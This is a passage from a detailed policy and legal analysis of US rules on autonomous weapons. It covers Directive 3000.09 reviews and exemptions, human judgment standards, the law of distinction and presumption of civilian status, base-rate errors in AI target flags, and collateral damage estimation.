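Rules of engagement may explain some of the confusion. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, cites a 2021 Pentagon press release on defenses against small drones. According to the release, the rules of engagement still required a human in the loop. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on those defenses, told reporters that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". An officer bound by such rules could easily mistake them for permanent policy, but whoever issued them could withdraw them without changing the directive.

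Some senior officers wanted to move away from that arrangement. In February 2020, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told senators that the military needed to apply the "human on the loop" concept to make decisions fast enough.

Craig Martell said in 2024 that a human in the loop was no longer possible for every decision, a remark that fits the directive much better. He promised instead "a responsible party who understands the boundaries of the technology" and takes responsibility for deploying it. That falls short of the directive's standard, because an officer can accept responsibility for deploying a system without having judged anything about the strike it carries out.

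### Who approves the weapon and what they check

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must all approve it. A working group that includes lawyers, testers, and AI specialists helps to "put the paper package together", as Horowitz described it, but the senior officials make the decision.

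For most programs, formal development starts fairly late, after the preliminary design review at the end of the phase in which engineers mature the technology and reduce its risks. By then an office may have spent years on a design in which a person only monitors the weapon, and changing it could be expensive.

| Subject | What officials verify before formal development | What officials verify before fielding |
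|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the system, its interface, its doctrine and the training allow it |
| Limits on an engagement | The weapon will stay within the intended time and area, or else stop or get operator input | No separate item, but testing must cover it |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the planned use account for the risk to them | No separate item, but the law of war and rules of engagement apply |
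| Testing | Adequate plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that staff can reprogram it quickly |
| Safety and security | The design minimizes failures and their consequences | Protections are in place, and staff monitor changes in the environment, the data and the weapon's use |
| AI | Plans exist for following the department's AI principles | The planned use follows them |
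| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the legal review |

The human judgment standard is harder to meet at the fielding review than at the first review, which an office can pass with a sound design on paper. Before fielding, the office must have demonstrated that people can exercise judgment with the actual screens, procedures and training. If the operator's only role is to stop bad attacks, a serious demonstration would include some. The directive does not specify that test, so an office could try to pass with an easier one.

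An approval covers later versions of a weapon unless their algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version. If officials had approved a weapon for use against ships at sea, for example, they would probably have to review it again before a command could use it against trucks in a city.

### Testing and legal review

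Every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon must be tested, whether or not it needs senior approval. The directive's section on testing covers AI in weapon systems but not most military AI, so NOTUS was only partly right to report that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI. Developers must check hardware and software, try the weapon in realistic conditions, and look for unanticipated behavior. After the first round of operational tests, engineers must test further changes to make sure those changes have not weakened critical safety features.

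The directive sets no maximum error rate. It has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee the development of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It also defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". It distinguishes this from the lowest possible risk, since a weapon that never fired would have no unintended engagements. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves officials to decide how many wrong strikes are acceptable.

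These tests can also miss errors that begin outside the weapon, such as a wrong entry in a target database. Testers would find those only if they tested the weapon together with the data it uses.

A proposed weapon needs a separate legal review, in which military lawyers examine whether it is consistent with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. They might ask whether troops can direct the weapon at a specific military target and whether a treaty bans it. Additional Protocol I requires its members to review new weapons. The United States is not a member and conducts its reviews under the Pentagon's own policies.

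Lawyers can approve a weapon in general without approving any particular attack. A commander may lawfully fire a missile at a warship, but knowingly firing the same missile at a ferry full of civilians is unlawful. Passing the review therefore does not relieve the people who use the weapon of their own duties.

Software updates make it unclear when legal review is complete. Legal scholars are still debating whether targeting software needs another review when developers retrain or replace the underlying model, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. For weapon systems, Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of a "modification", but it does not specify whether retraining counts as one. A sensible rule would depend on the update's effect. If a retrained model recognizes a new kind of vehicle as a target, lawyers should review it again even if the engineers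 consider the change routine.

### The exemptions and the waiver

Four categories of weapon do not need senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, or vehicles with people aboard, by intercepting sudden or overwhelming attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations
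- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming

In the last three categories, the weapon may select only equipment as its target. People can be inside that equipment, so the restriction does not guarantee that nobody will die. All four categories remain subject to the human judgment standard, testing and legal review.

Two of the categories are exempt only if a human monitors the weapon. The Pentagon therefore already accepts monitoring in place of senior review for weapons that intercept missiles heading for a ship. The case for this is strong, because waiting for approval could get the crew killed and an incoming missile is unlikely to be a civilian object.

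The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is harder to justify because no crew is at risk, so there is much less reason to let the weapon act before a person can decide. The Pentagon quietly added it in 2023, and the drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that it made an armed robot dog easier to develop. Unlike the exemption for crewed vehicles, it does not require the weapon to be intercepting a sudden or overwhelming attack. A command could argue that a drone deep in enemy territory is defending itself when it destroys a radar that has started to track it.

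In cases of "urgent military need", which the directive does not define, the deputy defense secretary can waive senior review. Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may request a waiver, so one who expects the others to object can try to bypass them. But the waiver covers only the senior review, and the weapon's owner must still meet the human judgment standard, test the weapon and obtain a legal review. Under the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver.

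Even without a waiver, pressure for speed can weaken the remaining checks. In a memo dated 5 November 2026, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and to report it to a task force. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that completed legal reviews will now go to the department's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The corrected memo also drops a line about a deputy general counsel helping to coordinate a review before fielding.

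Many counter-drone weapons probably qualify for an exemption, because they defend bases against equipment. Testers and lawyers are the main remaining check on those weapons. Hegseth's memo gives them a reason to worry more about delays than mistakes, though it doesn't tell them to approve anything unlawful.

### A monitored strike system on the flow chart

Suppose a command proposes the system described earlier, in which software sends a drone against a rocket launcher unless the officer on watch objects within 30 seconds. In this version, the drones hunt along 20 kilometers of mountain road, and the officer can still call one back until just before impact. The directive's flow chart would take the proposal through these steps:

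1. **An earlier approval, or semi-autonomous use only.** Officials have never approved a similar system, and the software selects the targets itself, so the proposal continues.
2. **Defense of people.** The command may argue that destroying launchers protects its base. But the exemption covers local defense that intercepts an attack, and these drones go looking for launchers that may not be about to fire.
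3. **Defense of uncrewed vehicles.** The drones' mission is to destroy launchers, so this exemption does not apply either.
4. **Non-lethal force.** The drones carry explosives.
5. **Senior review.** The command needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. If the officials refuse, it may not proceed.

If the drones instead waited for the officer to approve each launcher, the weapon would be semi-autonomous and would exit the flow chart at the first step, without senior review. The directive therefore makes it harder for a command to move an offensive weapon from human approval to human monitoring, which gives the command a reason to describe the weapon as semi-autonomous if it can.

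The reviewers would find it hardest to decide whether 30 seconds allows appropriate judgment. The command's best argument would be that the important judgment came earlier, when the commander chose the road, limited the operation to two hours and confirmed that civilians had left, and that the officer on watch is only a backup. Reviewers could reasonably agree if the intelligence is good and the launchers are easy to recognize.

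The reviewers should be more skeptical if farmers still drive trucks loaded with irrigation pipes along that road. The software might mistake the pipes for rockets, and the officer might face several alerts at once. The reviewers could then demand a smaller search area or a person's approval near villages, or they could reject the system. The directive allows any of these outcomes, and it also allows them to approve the system unchanged if they are willing to conclude that 30 seconds is appropriate.

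### How other standards compare

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons, informally at first and, since 2017, in a group of government experts. The forum works by consensus, so a single country can block a new treaty. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations have called for a preemptive ban. The US government does not support a ban, and argued in a March 2018 paper that automated targeting functions could help weapons hit military targets more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

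Critics of the US position usually want "meaningful human control". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), which wants a treaty, reported that virtually every state that spoke at a meeting that April stressed the need for some form of human control. Speakers differed on whether to call that control meaningful, appropriate, necessary or significant. An African group also recommended banning fully autonomous weapons that are not under human control.

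The Cove sets several of the later wordings side by side:

| Source | Wording |
|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| British policy on AI in defense, November 2024 | "appropriate human oversight" |
| NATO principles, revised in July 2024 | "appropriate levels of judgment and care; clear human responsibility shall apply" |
| Joint statement by 42 states, September 2025 | "meaningful human control" |

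The British position is closer to the joint statement than the table suggests, because other British policy refers to meaningful human control achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's wording closely resembles one of the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, under which personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible. NATO's principle concerns how people behave, whereas the standard in Directive 3000.09 concerns what a weapon's design allows.

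Reviewers of the rocket launcher system would probably ask different questions under a "judgment" standard than under a "control" standard. They could give most weight to the commander's choices before launch under a judgment standard, while a control standard would give them more reason to ask whether the officer on watch understood what the software was doing and had enough time to stop it. But neither "appropriate" judgment nor "meaningful" control specifies how many seconds the officer needs.

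DiNapoli thinks the Pentagon should adopt meaningful human control as its standard for AI in targeting, and that it already applies such a standard in a "disjointed form" at various stages of a weapon's development and use. He also wants officials to stop relying on the idea of a human "in the loop", partly because the loop's boundaries depend on who draws them. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a safe distance. His more serious objection is that requiring a human in the loop sets no minimum quality for the human's contribution.

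### Adaptable or too vague to enforce

Horowitz's team drafted an adaptable text to avoid the kind of problem a fixed rule would cause. If a person had to approve every shot, a ship could not defend itself against a salvo of missiles. A minimum review time would be no better, because thirty seconds might be enough to recognize a missile over open water but far too short to determine whether a house contains a family.

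Because the standard is flexible, reviewers must decide what it requires in each case, and the Pentagon says little about their reviews. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported the same lack of disclosure nine months after the 2023 update to Directive 3000.09. Some secrecy about weapons is reasonable, but outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers have ever rejected a weapon because it left people too little time to think, or whether they treat similar weapons alike.

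The human judgment standard can allow requirements to vary between weapons and still be definite for each one. The Cove proposes that Australia publish a matrix of requirements based on the stage of targeting, the time available and the role of the AI. It also suggests procedures that units could try now, such as requiring a second person to approve AI-recommended strikes that are likely to harm civilians. The Pentagon could similarly record in each approval what the operator must know, how much time the operator must have and when the weapon must wait for a person. Commanders would then have limits to follow, and investigators could compare what happened with those limits.

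Gallego doubts that 90 days was long enough for officials to analyze the risks of the update that Trump ordered in June. In his letter, he warns that an enemy could trigger an accident by manipulating a system the Pentagon had fielded hastily, and that an ally might respond by restricting US access to its bases or airspace.

If a new edition appears, its exemptions will deserve as much attention as the sentence on human judgment. The 2023 edition kept that sentence but let more weapons avoid senior review. A new edition could also keep it while exempting offensive systems that a person only monitors.

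## Identifying a lawful target

A weapon that has passed every review under Directive 3000.09 still needs a lawful target each time someone uses it. Under the rule of distinction, the people responsible for a strike must establish that the target is lawful before anyone weighs the likely harm to bystanders. Most targeting software finds and labels possible targets, so this is the rule it affects most directly.

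### The rule and the US position on it

Additional Protocol I sets out the principle of distinction in four articles. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. Article 50 defines a civilian, roughly, as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or a similar fighting group. Article 51, as reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Article 52 protects civilian objects and defines military objectives.

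Article 51 also bans indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, or if it uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. For example, a crew that fires rockets into a town because enemy troops are somewhere in it breaks this rule, even if the rockets happen to hit the troops.

The law journal article *Command Responsibility* (2021) notes that the United States, although not a party to the protocol, supports many of its provisions as customary law or longstanding US practice. The US position differs from the protocol mostly in the details.

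| Rule | Article | US position |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives | 48 | Accepts it as custom |
| Civilians lose protection while they take a direct part in hostilities | 51(3) | Accepts the underlying principle as custom, but not the exact wording |
| No indiscriminate attacks | 51(4) | Accepts the ban as custom |
| Definition of a military objective | 52(2) | Accepts the definition but reads it more broadly than many allies do |
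| Presume civilian status in case of doubt | 50(1), 52(3) | Rejected it for decades; the Pentagon has accepted a qualified version since July 2023 |

### The two-part test for objects

An object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. First, it must make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action through its "nature, location, purpose or use", a phrase that *Legitimate Military Objectives* quotes from Article 52. Second, destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

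A tank contributes to military action by its nature. A hill can contribute by its location, a hotel by its use if troops are sleeping there, and a bridge by its purpose if the enemy is about to cross it. The law still rules out attacking any of them if the attack would bring no military advantage. Bombing a fortified hill may bring none if the enemy has abandoned it and has no way back.

Whether an object is a lawful target can change quickly. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which states have mandated to protect people affected by war, gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a military objective only while the army uses it that way, and it regains its protection once it returns to civilian work. It looks the same from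 above in both cases, so an analyst cannot determine its status from image recognition alone.

Objects that are military by nature are easier for software to identify. Few civilian objects look like a warship or a mobile missile launcher, and a warship's military status does not change quickly. Purpose is the hardest category because it depends on how the enemy intends to use an object. Cues to that intent are subtle and vary from case to case, so the ICRC considers them a poor fit for the fixed target profiles that autonomous weapons use.

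The United States holds that military objectives can include objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, as well as those it fights with. On that reading, an oil facility whose sales pay for a war can qualify. Many other governments disagree. The dispute is older than AI, but a model trained on US target lists would probably reproduce the broader reading, and an ally who used it might not notice.

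### People and the reasons for attacking them

Forces may attack some people because of who they are and others only because of what they are doing. Lawyers call the first kind of targeting status-based and the second conduct-based.

Soldiers are lawful targets because of their status, even when they are asleep or eating. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) also applies this rule to members of militias and volunteer corps, and to people sufficiently associated with armed groups. Under some rules of engagement, US forces may attack members of any group the Pentagon has declared hostile. The department has let only certain officials make that declaration, so software should not be able to declare a group hostile.

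Civilians are lawful targets only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and whether they are doing so can depend on motive. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If the thief is helping the other side, forces may attack for as long as the participation lasts. Stealing the weapons to sell them for personal gain is not direct participation, so that thief remains protected, even though the two thefts could look identical on video.

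A person's status can be hard to establish when fighters wear no uniform. Software may infer that a man belongs to an armed group because he calls its members and visits their houses, but a member's brother, doctor or landlord might do the same. Relying on that inference means treating his behavior as proof of membership, and membership would expose him to attack at any time.

Even a uniformed soldier is protected from attack after surrendering or becoming too badly wounded to fight. A soldier who bends to lay down a rifle may move much like one who is about to raise it. According to the ICRC, governments also disagree about white flags, which the US and Canada treat as a wish to negotiate and France and Belgium treat as surrender. A programmer writing a rule for white flags would have to choose one meaning, and soldiers in the field might intend the other.

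### Doubt and the 2023 revision

Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. When in doubt, attackers must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action.

The United States long opposed both rules. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in 1985 that enemies could use the rules to accuse captured Americans of war crimes, and that the rules would give guerrillas protection. Until 2023 the Law of War Manual stated that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists" under customary law. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* quotes another reason the drafters gave, that a presumption could encourage defenders to ignore their duty to keep military objectives apart from civilians.

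In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed its position. Under the revised text, commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, then the department's general counsel, announced the change in the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023). She added that commanders could still make timely decisions based on good-faith assessments of what they knew, including in high-intensity conflicts.

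The revision may have changed less in practice than its wording suggests. According to one argument in Lawfare, the old manual already came close to a presumption because it allowed attacks only on military objectives. The new rule also stops well short of requiring certainty. Commanders start from the presumption but may depart from it once the information points to a military objective, even if some doubt remains.

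It is less clear whether the presumption binds the United States as law. In the Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* (2024), James Schoettler, who teaches law at Georgetown, explains that the revised manual describes the presumption as the Pentagon's view of customary law. But the manual does not necessarily represent the whole government's view, and the department may change its interpretation. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law did not list the presumptions as separate rules, presumably because states disagreed about them. Schoettler still expects most experts to treat the new text as the US position. If they are right, a commander who ignores the presumption could be violating international law and not just department guidance.

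The United States had already accepted this presumption for mines and booby traps in 1999, when it ratified a treaty that has the same rule for houses, schools and similar objects. Mines are crude autonomous weapons because whoever or whatever comes close sets them off, so the idea that the user of such a weapon should presume civilian status is not new to US law.

### Legal duties fall on people

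The Law of War Manual states, in discussing autonomous weapons, that the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons, not on weapons. For example, the person who fires a missile, rather than the missile itself, can comply with distinction or violate it.

This answers the common objection that autonomous weapons are unlawful because machines cannot tell civilians from combatants. According to the manual, a commander may use a weapon that cannot tell them apart if the circumstances make a lawful result likely enough. For example, a torpedo that homes on any large ship could be lawful in waters where the commander has good reason to believe there are only enemy warships. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly argues that distinction limits how forces may use these weapons but does not ban them.

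Under the manual's position, officers also cannot shift their duty to the software. An officer who orders a strike on a school cannot satisfy the law by pointing out that the program labeled it a barracks. But this position does not establish how much an officer must do to meet the duty. As with the directive's human judgment standard, an officer could try to meet it through decisions made before switching a system on.

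### The Red Cross position

The ICRC agrees that the duties belong to people. It holds that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that determination to a machine. However, it disagrees with the Pentagon about how much freedom this leaves.

The ICRC's reasoning starts from the fact that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular object it will strike, and may not know when or where the strike will happen. So when activating the weapon, the user has to judge whether every strike it might carry out would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it is active. That might be possible for a weapon that watches an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes, but not for one that roams a city for a day looking for trucks.

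From this the ICRC derives limits on targets, duration, area and scale. It makes clear in a companion paper (2026) that it does not want to ban all autonomous weapons. Its latest proposals are in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which it prepared in August for the UN talks on these weapons. The ICRC called the negotiators' draft a sufficient basis for treaty talks, but asked states to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and to restore an earlier rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature.

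The ICRC acknowledges that these proposals would go beyond existing law, and they do not bind US forces. Its case is stronger for people than for objects, because a person's legal status can change in seconds and no one has shown that a weapon can reliably recognize surrender. The restriction on objects is too rigid. A commander who knows from continuous surveillance that a requisitioned truck is full of soldiers has better grounds for attacking it than for attacking a tank that a weapon has merely matched to a silhouette. But a weapon that searches for such trucks by itself lacks that information, and similar trucks may be carrying families out of the same area.

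The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, accepts that commanders can use decision-support software, and that good software may reduce civilian harm by tracking where civilians are or recognizing protective emblems. But it says a human must decide whether an object is a military objective. That decision must not rest on the software's output alone, and users must check the output against all other reasonably available intelligence. Someone who attacks on the output alone is acting, in the ICRC's phrase, as a "human rubber stamp".

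### When AI nominates the target

The two positions lead to similar results when a person decides on each strike, and to different ones when software starts the attack.

| Situation | Under the Pentagon's position | Under the ICRC's position |
|---|---|---|
| Software nominates a building and a commander decides whether to strike | The commander must judge in good faith, on the available information, that it is a military objective | The same, and the software's output cannot be the only basis |
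| Software selects a tank and a weapon strikes unless someone objects | Lawful if the people who set up and activated the system had good enough grounds to expect lawful strikes | Acceptable only within strict limits on area, time and the presence of civilians, with effective supervision |
| The same system selects a requisitioned truck | Lawful in principle, though good grounds are harder to come by | New rules should prohibit it |
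| The same system selects a person | Lawful in principle if the person is a combatant or is taking a direct part in hostilities | New rules should prohibit it |

The 2023 presumption is hard to reconcile with one form of human monitoring, in which a building stays on a target list unless an analyst finds a reason to remove it. The law treats a building as protected until someone has information that changes its status, so under the manual an analyst with no information about a building should leave it alone. But if that analyst does nothing, the building stays on the list.

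A command could defend the system by arguing that the software's flag is itself information that the building is a military objective. That may be true, but how much the flag proves depends on how often flags are wrong.

### Why an accurate system can produce unreliable flags

Suppose a system scans 50 military and 950 civilian objects in a district. It flags 90% of the military objects and 5% of the civilian ones.

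| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Civilian | about 48 | about 902 | 950 |
| Total | about 93 | about 907 | 1,000 |

The system classified about 95% of the objects correctly, so a contractor could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate. But of the 93 objects it flagged, 45 are military and 48 are civilian, so a flagged object is slightly more likely to be civilian than military.

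The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a flagged object is military:

(0.90 × 0.05) ÷ (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49

The false flags outnumber the correct ones because there are 19 civilian objects for every military one, so a small share of the civilian objects can outnumber a large share of the military ones. Statisticians call the proportion of military objects the base rate, and it can matter more than the quality of the software.

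| Military objects per 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | about 95% |
| 50 | 45 | about 48 | about 49% |
| 5 | 4 or 5 | about 50 | about 8% |

The software is identical in all three rows. On a test range where half the objects were military, 1 flag in 20 would be wrong. In a city with five military objects per thousand, about 11 flags in 12 would be wrong. A commander who knows only the test result cannot tell how far to trust a flag in that city.

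To make nine flags in ten correct in the original district, engineers would have to cut the software's false positive rate from 5% to about 0.5%. Adding a second source of evidence can improve accuracy as much. If analysts checked the 93 flagged objects against equally accurate and wholly independent radio intercepts, they would confirm the flags on about 41 military objects and two or three civilian ones. About 94% of the confirmed objects would then be military. The gain disappears if the two sources share an error, for example because both draw on a map that still shows a school as a barracks.

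Even 94% accuracy would not settle the legal question, because the law sets no percentage above which an attack becomes lawful. Accuracy describes a system's performance over many objects, but the commander has to reach a reasonable belief about the specific object to be attacked. If a drone operator can see children playing outside a flagged building, the software's average record is no reason to disregard that observation.

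The software may also identify an object without establishing that it is a lawful target. A label such as "military truck" does not show what military advantage would come from destroying that truck today. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that states may come to "treat probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment". Probabilities still belong in the assessment, since human analysts also make mistakes and rarely know their own error rates. A commander who knows that half of the software's flags are wrong is better informed than one who doesn't know the error rate, but cannot claim in good faith that a flag alone shows that a building is a military objective.

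### A depot beside a clinic

In a hypothetical case, software flags a warehouse on the edge of a town as an arms store. Drone video shows trucks unloading long crates there at night. An enemy supply officer's phone has connected to the nearest cell tower twice in the past week. A clinic stands 30 meters from the warehouse, on the same street.

Each clue has an innocent explanation. The crates might hold pipes or medical equipment, and the trucks might be supplying the clinic. The mast serves the whole street, so the officer may have been seeing a doctor. Because a warehouse normally serves civilian purposes, the commander must start by presuming this one is protected.

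Before treating it as a military objective, the commander must know several things:

1. **What is inside.** Someone should have evidence of weapons that does not come from the same video the software used, such as a reliable informant or an intercepted delivery order.
2. **Who uses the building.** Arms that belong to the enemy's forces contribute to its military action. A locked room of hunting rifles, or a store that the town police use for ordinary work, probably does not.
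3. **Whether the weapons are still there.** A week-old sighting may describe a depot that the enemy has since emptied. The building would then have become an ordinary warehouse again, unless there is good evidence that the enemy intends to refill it.
4. **What destroying it would achieve.** If the store supplies a unit that is attacking nearby, the advantage is easy to state. If the shells fit only guns that the enemy has already lost, there may be no definite advantage.
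5. **Where the depot ends and the clinic begins.** States must respect and protect all medical units, civilian or military, as the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog explains. If the clinic keeps its medicines in one half of the warehouse, the commander cannot treat the whole building as an arms store without further inquiry.
6. **Why the software flagged it.** The commander needs to know which clues produced the flag, how old they were, and how often the system is wrong about warehouses in towns like this one.

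The commander does not need to be certain on every point, but the software has given at most a partial answer to the first question and a weak clue to the second. Suppose an informant and an intercepted order then confirm that an enemy brigade is drawing rockets from the warehouse this week and that the clinic uses no part of it. The commander may now treat the warehouse as a military objective. The clinic, which is 30 meters from the stored explosives, is still a protected building.

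## Weighing civilian harm and taking precautions

The commander in the depot example has good grounds to treat the warehouse as a military objective, but a clinic stands 30 meters away. Before ordering a strike, the commander must judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and must take feasible steps to reduce it. According to the ICRC, civilian deaths in an attack on a lawful target can be lawful only if the attacker met both duties.

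### What proportionality compares

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I bans attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires planners to refrain from launching attacks that would be excessive under the same test. The US Law of War Manual uses similar wording. According to the part reproduced in the course reader *Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), military necessity justifies some incidental harm, but even necessary actions must not be "unreasonable or excessive".

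Civilian harm here means death or injury to civilians and damage to civilian objects. Civilians count even if they are inside or right beside a military target. The Pentagon tightened its manual on this point in December 2016, and Savage's *To Protect Civilians, Pentagon Tightens Rules on Combat* mentions human shields and workers at weapons factories among the people affected. If civilian laborers unload the crates at the depot, the commander must count them too.

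Lawyers disagree about whether commanders must count harm that comes later. If a strike cuts the power to a hospital, patients on ventilators may die within the hour, and other people may fall ill months later because a water plant has stopped. Under the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, commanders count the immediate deaths but not remote harm. Just Security's *The Principle of Proportionality in the DoD Law of War Manual* criticizes the manual's approach to indirect harm. It also criticizes the manual's treatment of wounded soldiers and military medical facilities, which would matter if the hospital treated soldiers.

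The military advantage must be concrete and direct, such as fewer rockets landing on friendly troops this week, rather than a vague hope that the enemy will lose heart. The United States assesses the advantage of an attack as a whole, not bomb by bomb, and in the context of the wider war. A commander who counts advantages months away should count civilian harm over the same period. For example, unexploded bomblets may keep enemy troops out of a valley all summer, but they may also kill farmers there.

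Under the proportionality rule, an attacker has to assess the civilian harm and the military advantage systematically, then judge whether the harm is out of proportion. Harm is not "excessive" just because it is slightly greater than the advantage. The Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* quotes the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, who writes that the rule "is not a balancing test nor a scale resting at equilibrium".

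### What a reasonable commander could have known

Courts judge the commander's decision by what a reasonable person in the same position would have expected. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. To assess proportionality, it asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

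This standard excludes hindsight because commanders have to decide before they know the result. A rule based on results would punish bad luck and excuse a reckless attack that happened to hurt nobody. But an honest belief is not enough if the commander ignored information that was easy to get.

Gillard (2018) explains in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* that the same rules apply to planned strikes and to strikes on fleeting targets. However, the information reasonably available can differ greatly. For example, staff may have studied a depot for a month but a moving truck for only four minutes. The quality of intelligence analysis also matters. Voss (2025) warns in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* that weak analysis can distort target identification, the proportionality assessment and the warnings to civilians.

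AI could raise the standard by making more information available. If a simple search of Maven would find video of patients arriving at the clinic, a commander can hardly claim that nobody could have known about them. Staff can't watch every feed, however, so the standard still depends on what they could reasonably have found in the time they had.

### How US forces estimate collateral damage

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the standard method US analysts use to estimate civilian harm. The Pentagon has since replaced that document, and the current edition dates from 31 July 2024. The method has kept its basic structure of five levels of analysis, which the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) still covers.

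The 2015 method starts from five questions:

1. Have staff positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or hazards such as toxic chemicals within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method of attack reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties are likely?
5. Would the harm be excessive, and does a higher commander need to decide?

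To answer the second question, an analyst looks up a radius for the weapon and draws it around the target. The radius combines the reach of the blast and fragments with the likely error in locating the target and delivering the weapon. If no civilian object lies inside it, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level.

| Level | What the analyst examines |
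|---|---|
| 1 | The danger area for conventional weapons in general |
| 2 | The danger area for precision-guided weapons |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze |
| 4 | A weapon chosen to limit harm, usually one that explodes underground or inside the target, and the construction of nearby buildings |
| 5 | The expected number of civilian casualties |

At the first three levels, "low" means that a person standing unprotected in the open at the edge of the radius has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. At level four, it means that the blast would cause less than 1% structural damage to nearby buildings.

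At level five, the analyst calculates a casualty estimate for each affected building or outdoor area:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

The number of people comes from a table of typical densities for each kind of building by day, at night and during special events, unless staff have better local intelligence. The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25. For an indoor site, the factor is 1 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if it lies only in the outer half. The analyst adds up the results and rounds up to a whole number.

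### Why the estimate cannot settle the question

The formula does not account for what the strike would achieve. Eight expected deaths might not be excessive if the strike stopped a rocket attack on a crowded base, but they would plainly be excessive if it only destroyed a parked truck. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders to treat the estimate as one input among many, and not to use it as the sole reason for delaying fire on a lawful target. The French military's joint doctrine center similarly describes its own method as a decision-support tool "rather than a restrictive framework" (CICDE, 2014).

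The 2015 method included a cutoff for expected civilian casualties, set separately for each operation. The cutoff determined who could approve a strike, not whether the strike was lawful. If the estimate exceeded the cutoff at every possible time of attack, the strike needed approval from the defense secretary or the president, unless they had delegated that authority. If only the daytime estimate was too high, the analyst marked the target "Night attack only".

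According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon removed the cutoff from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, defended such cutoffs, saying they force commanders to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable. She has a point, but commanders can also treat a cutoff as a quota. If the limit is ten, a strike expected to kill nine civilians can seem acceptable before anyone has asked what military purpose it serves.

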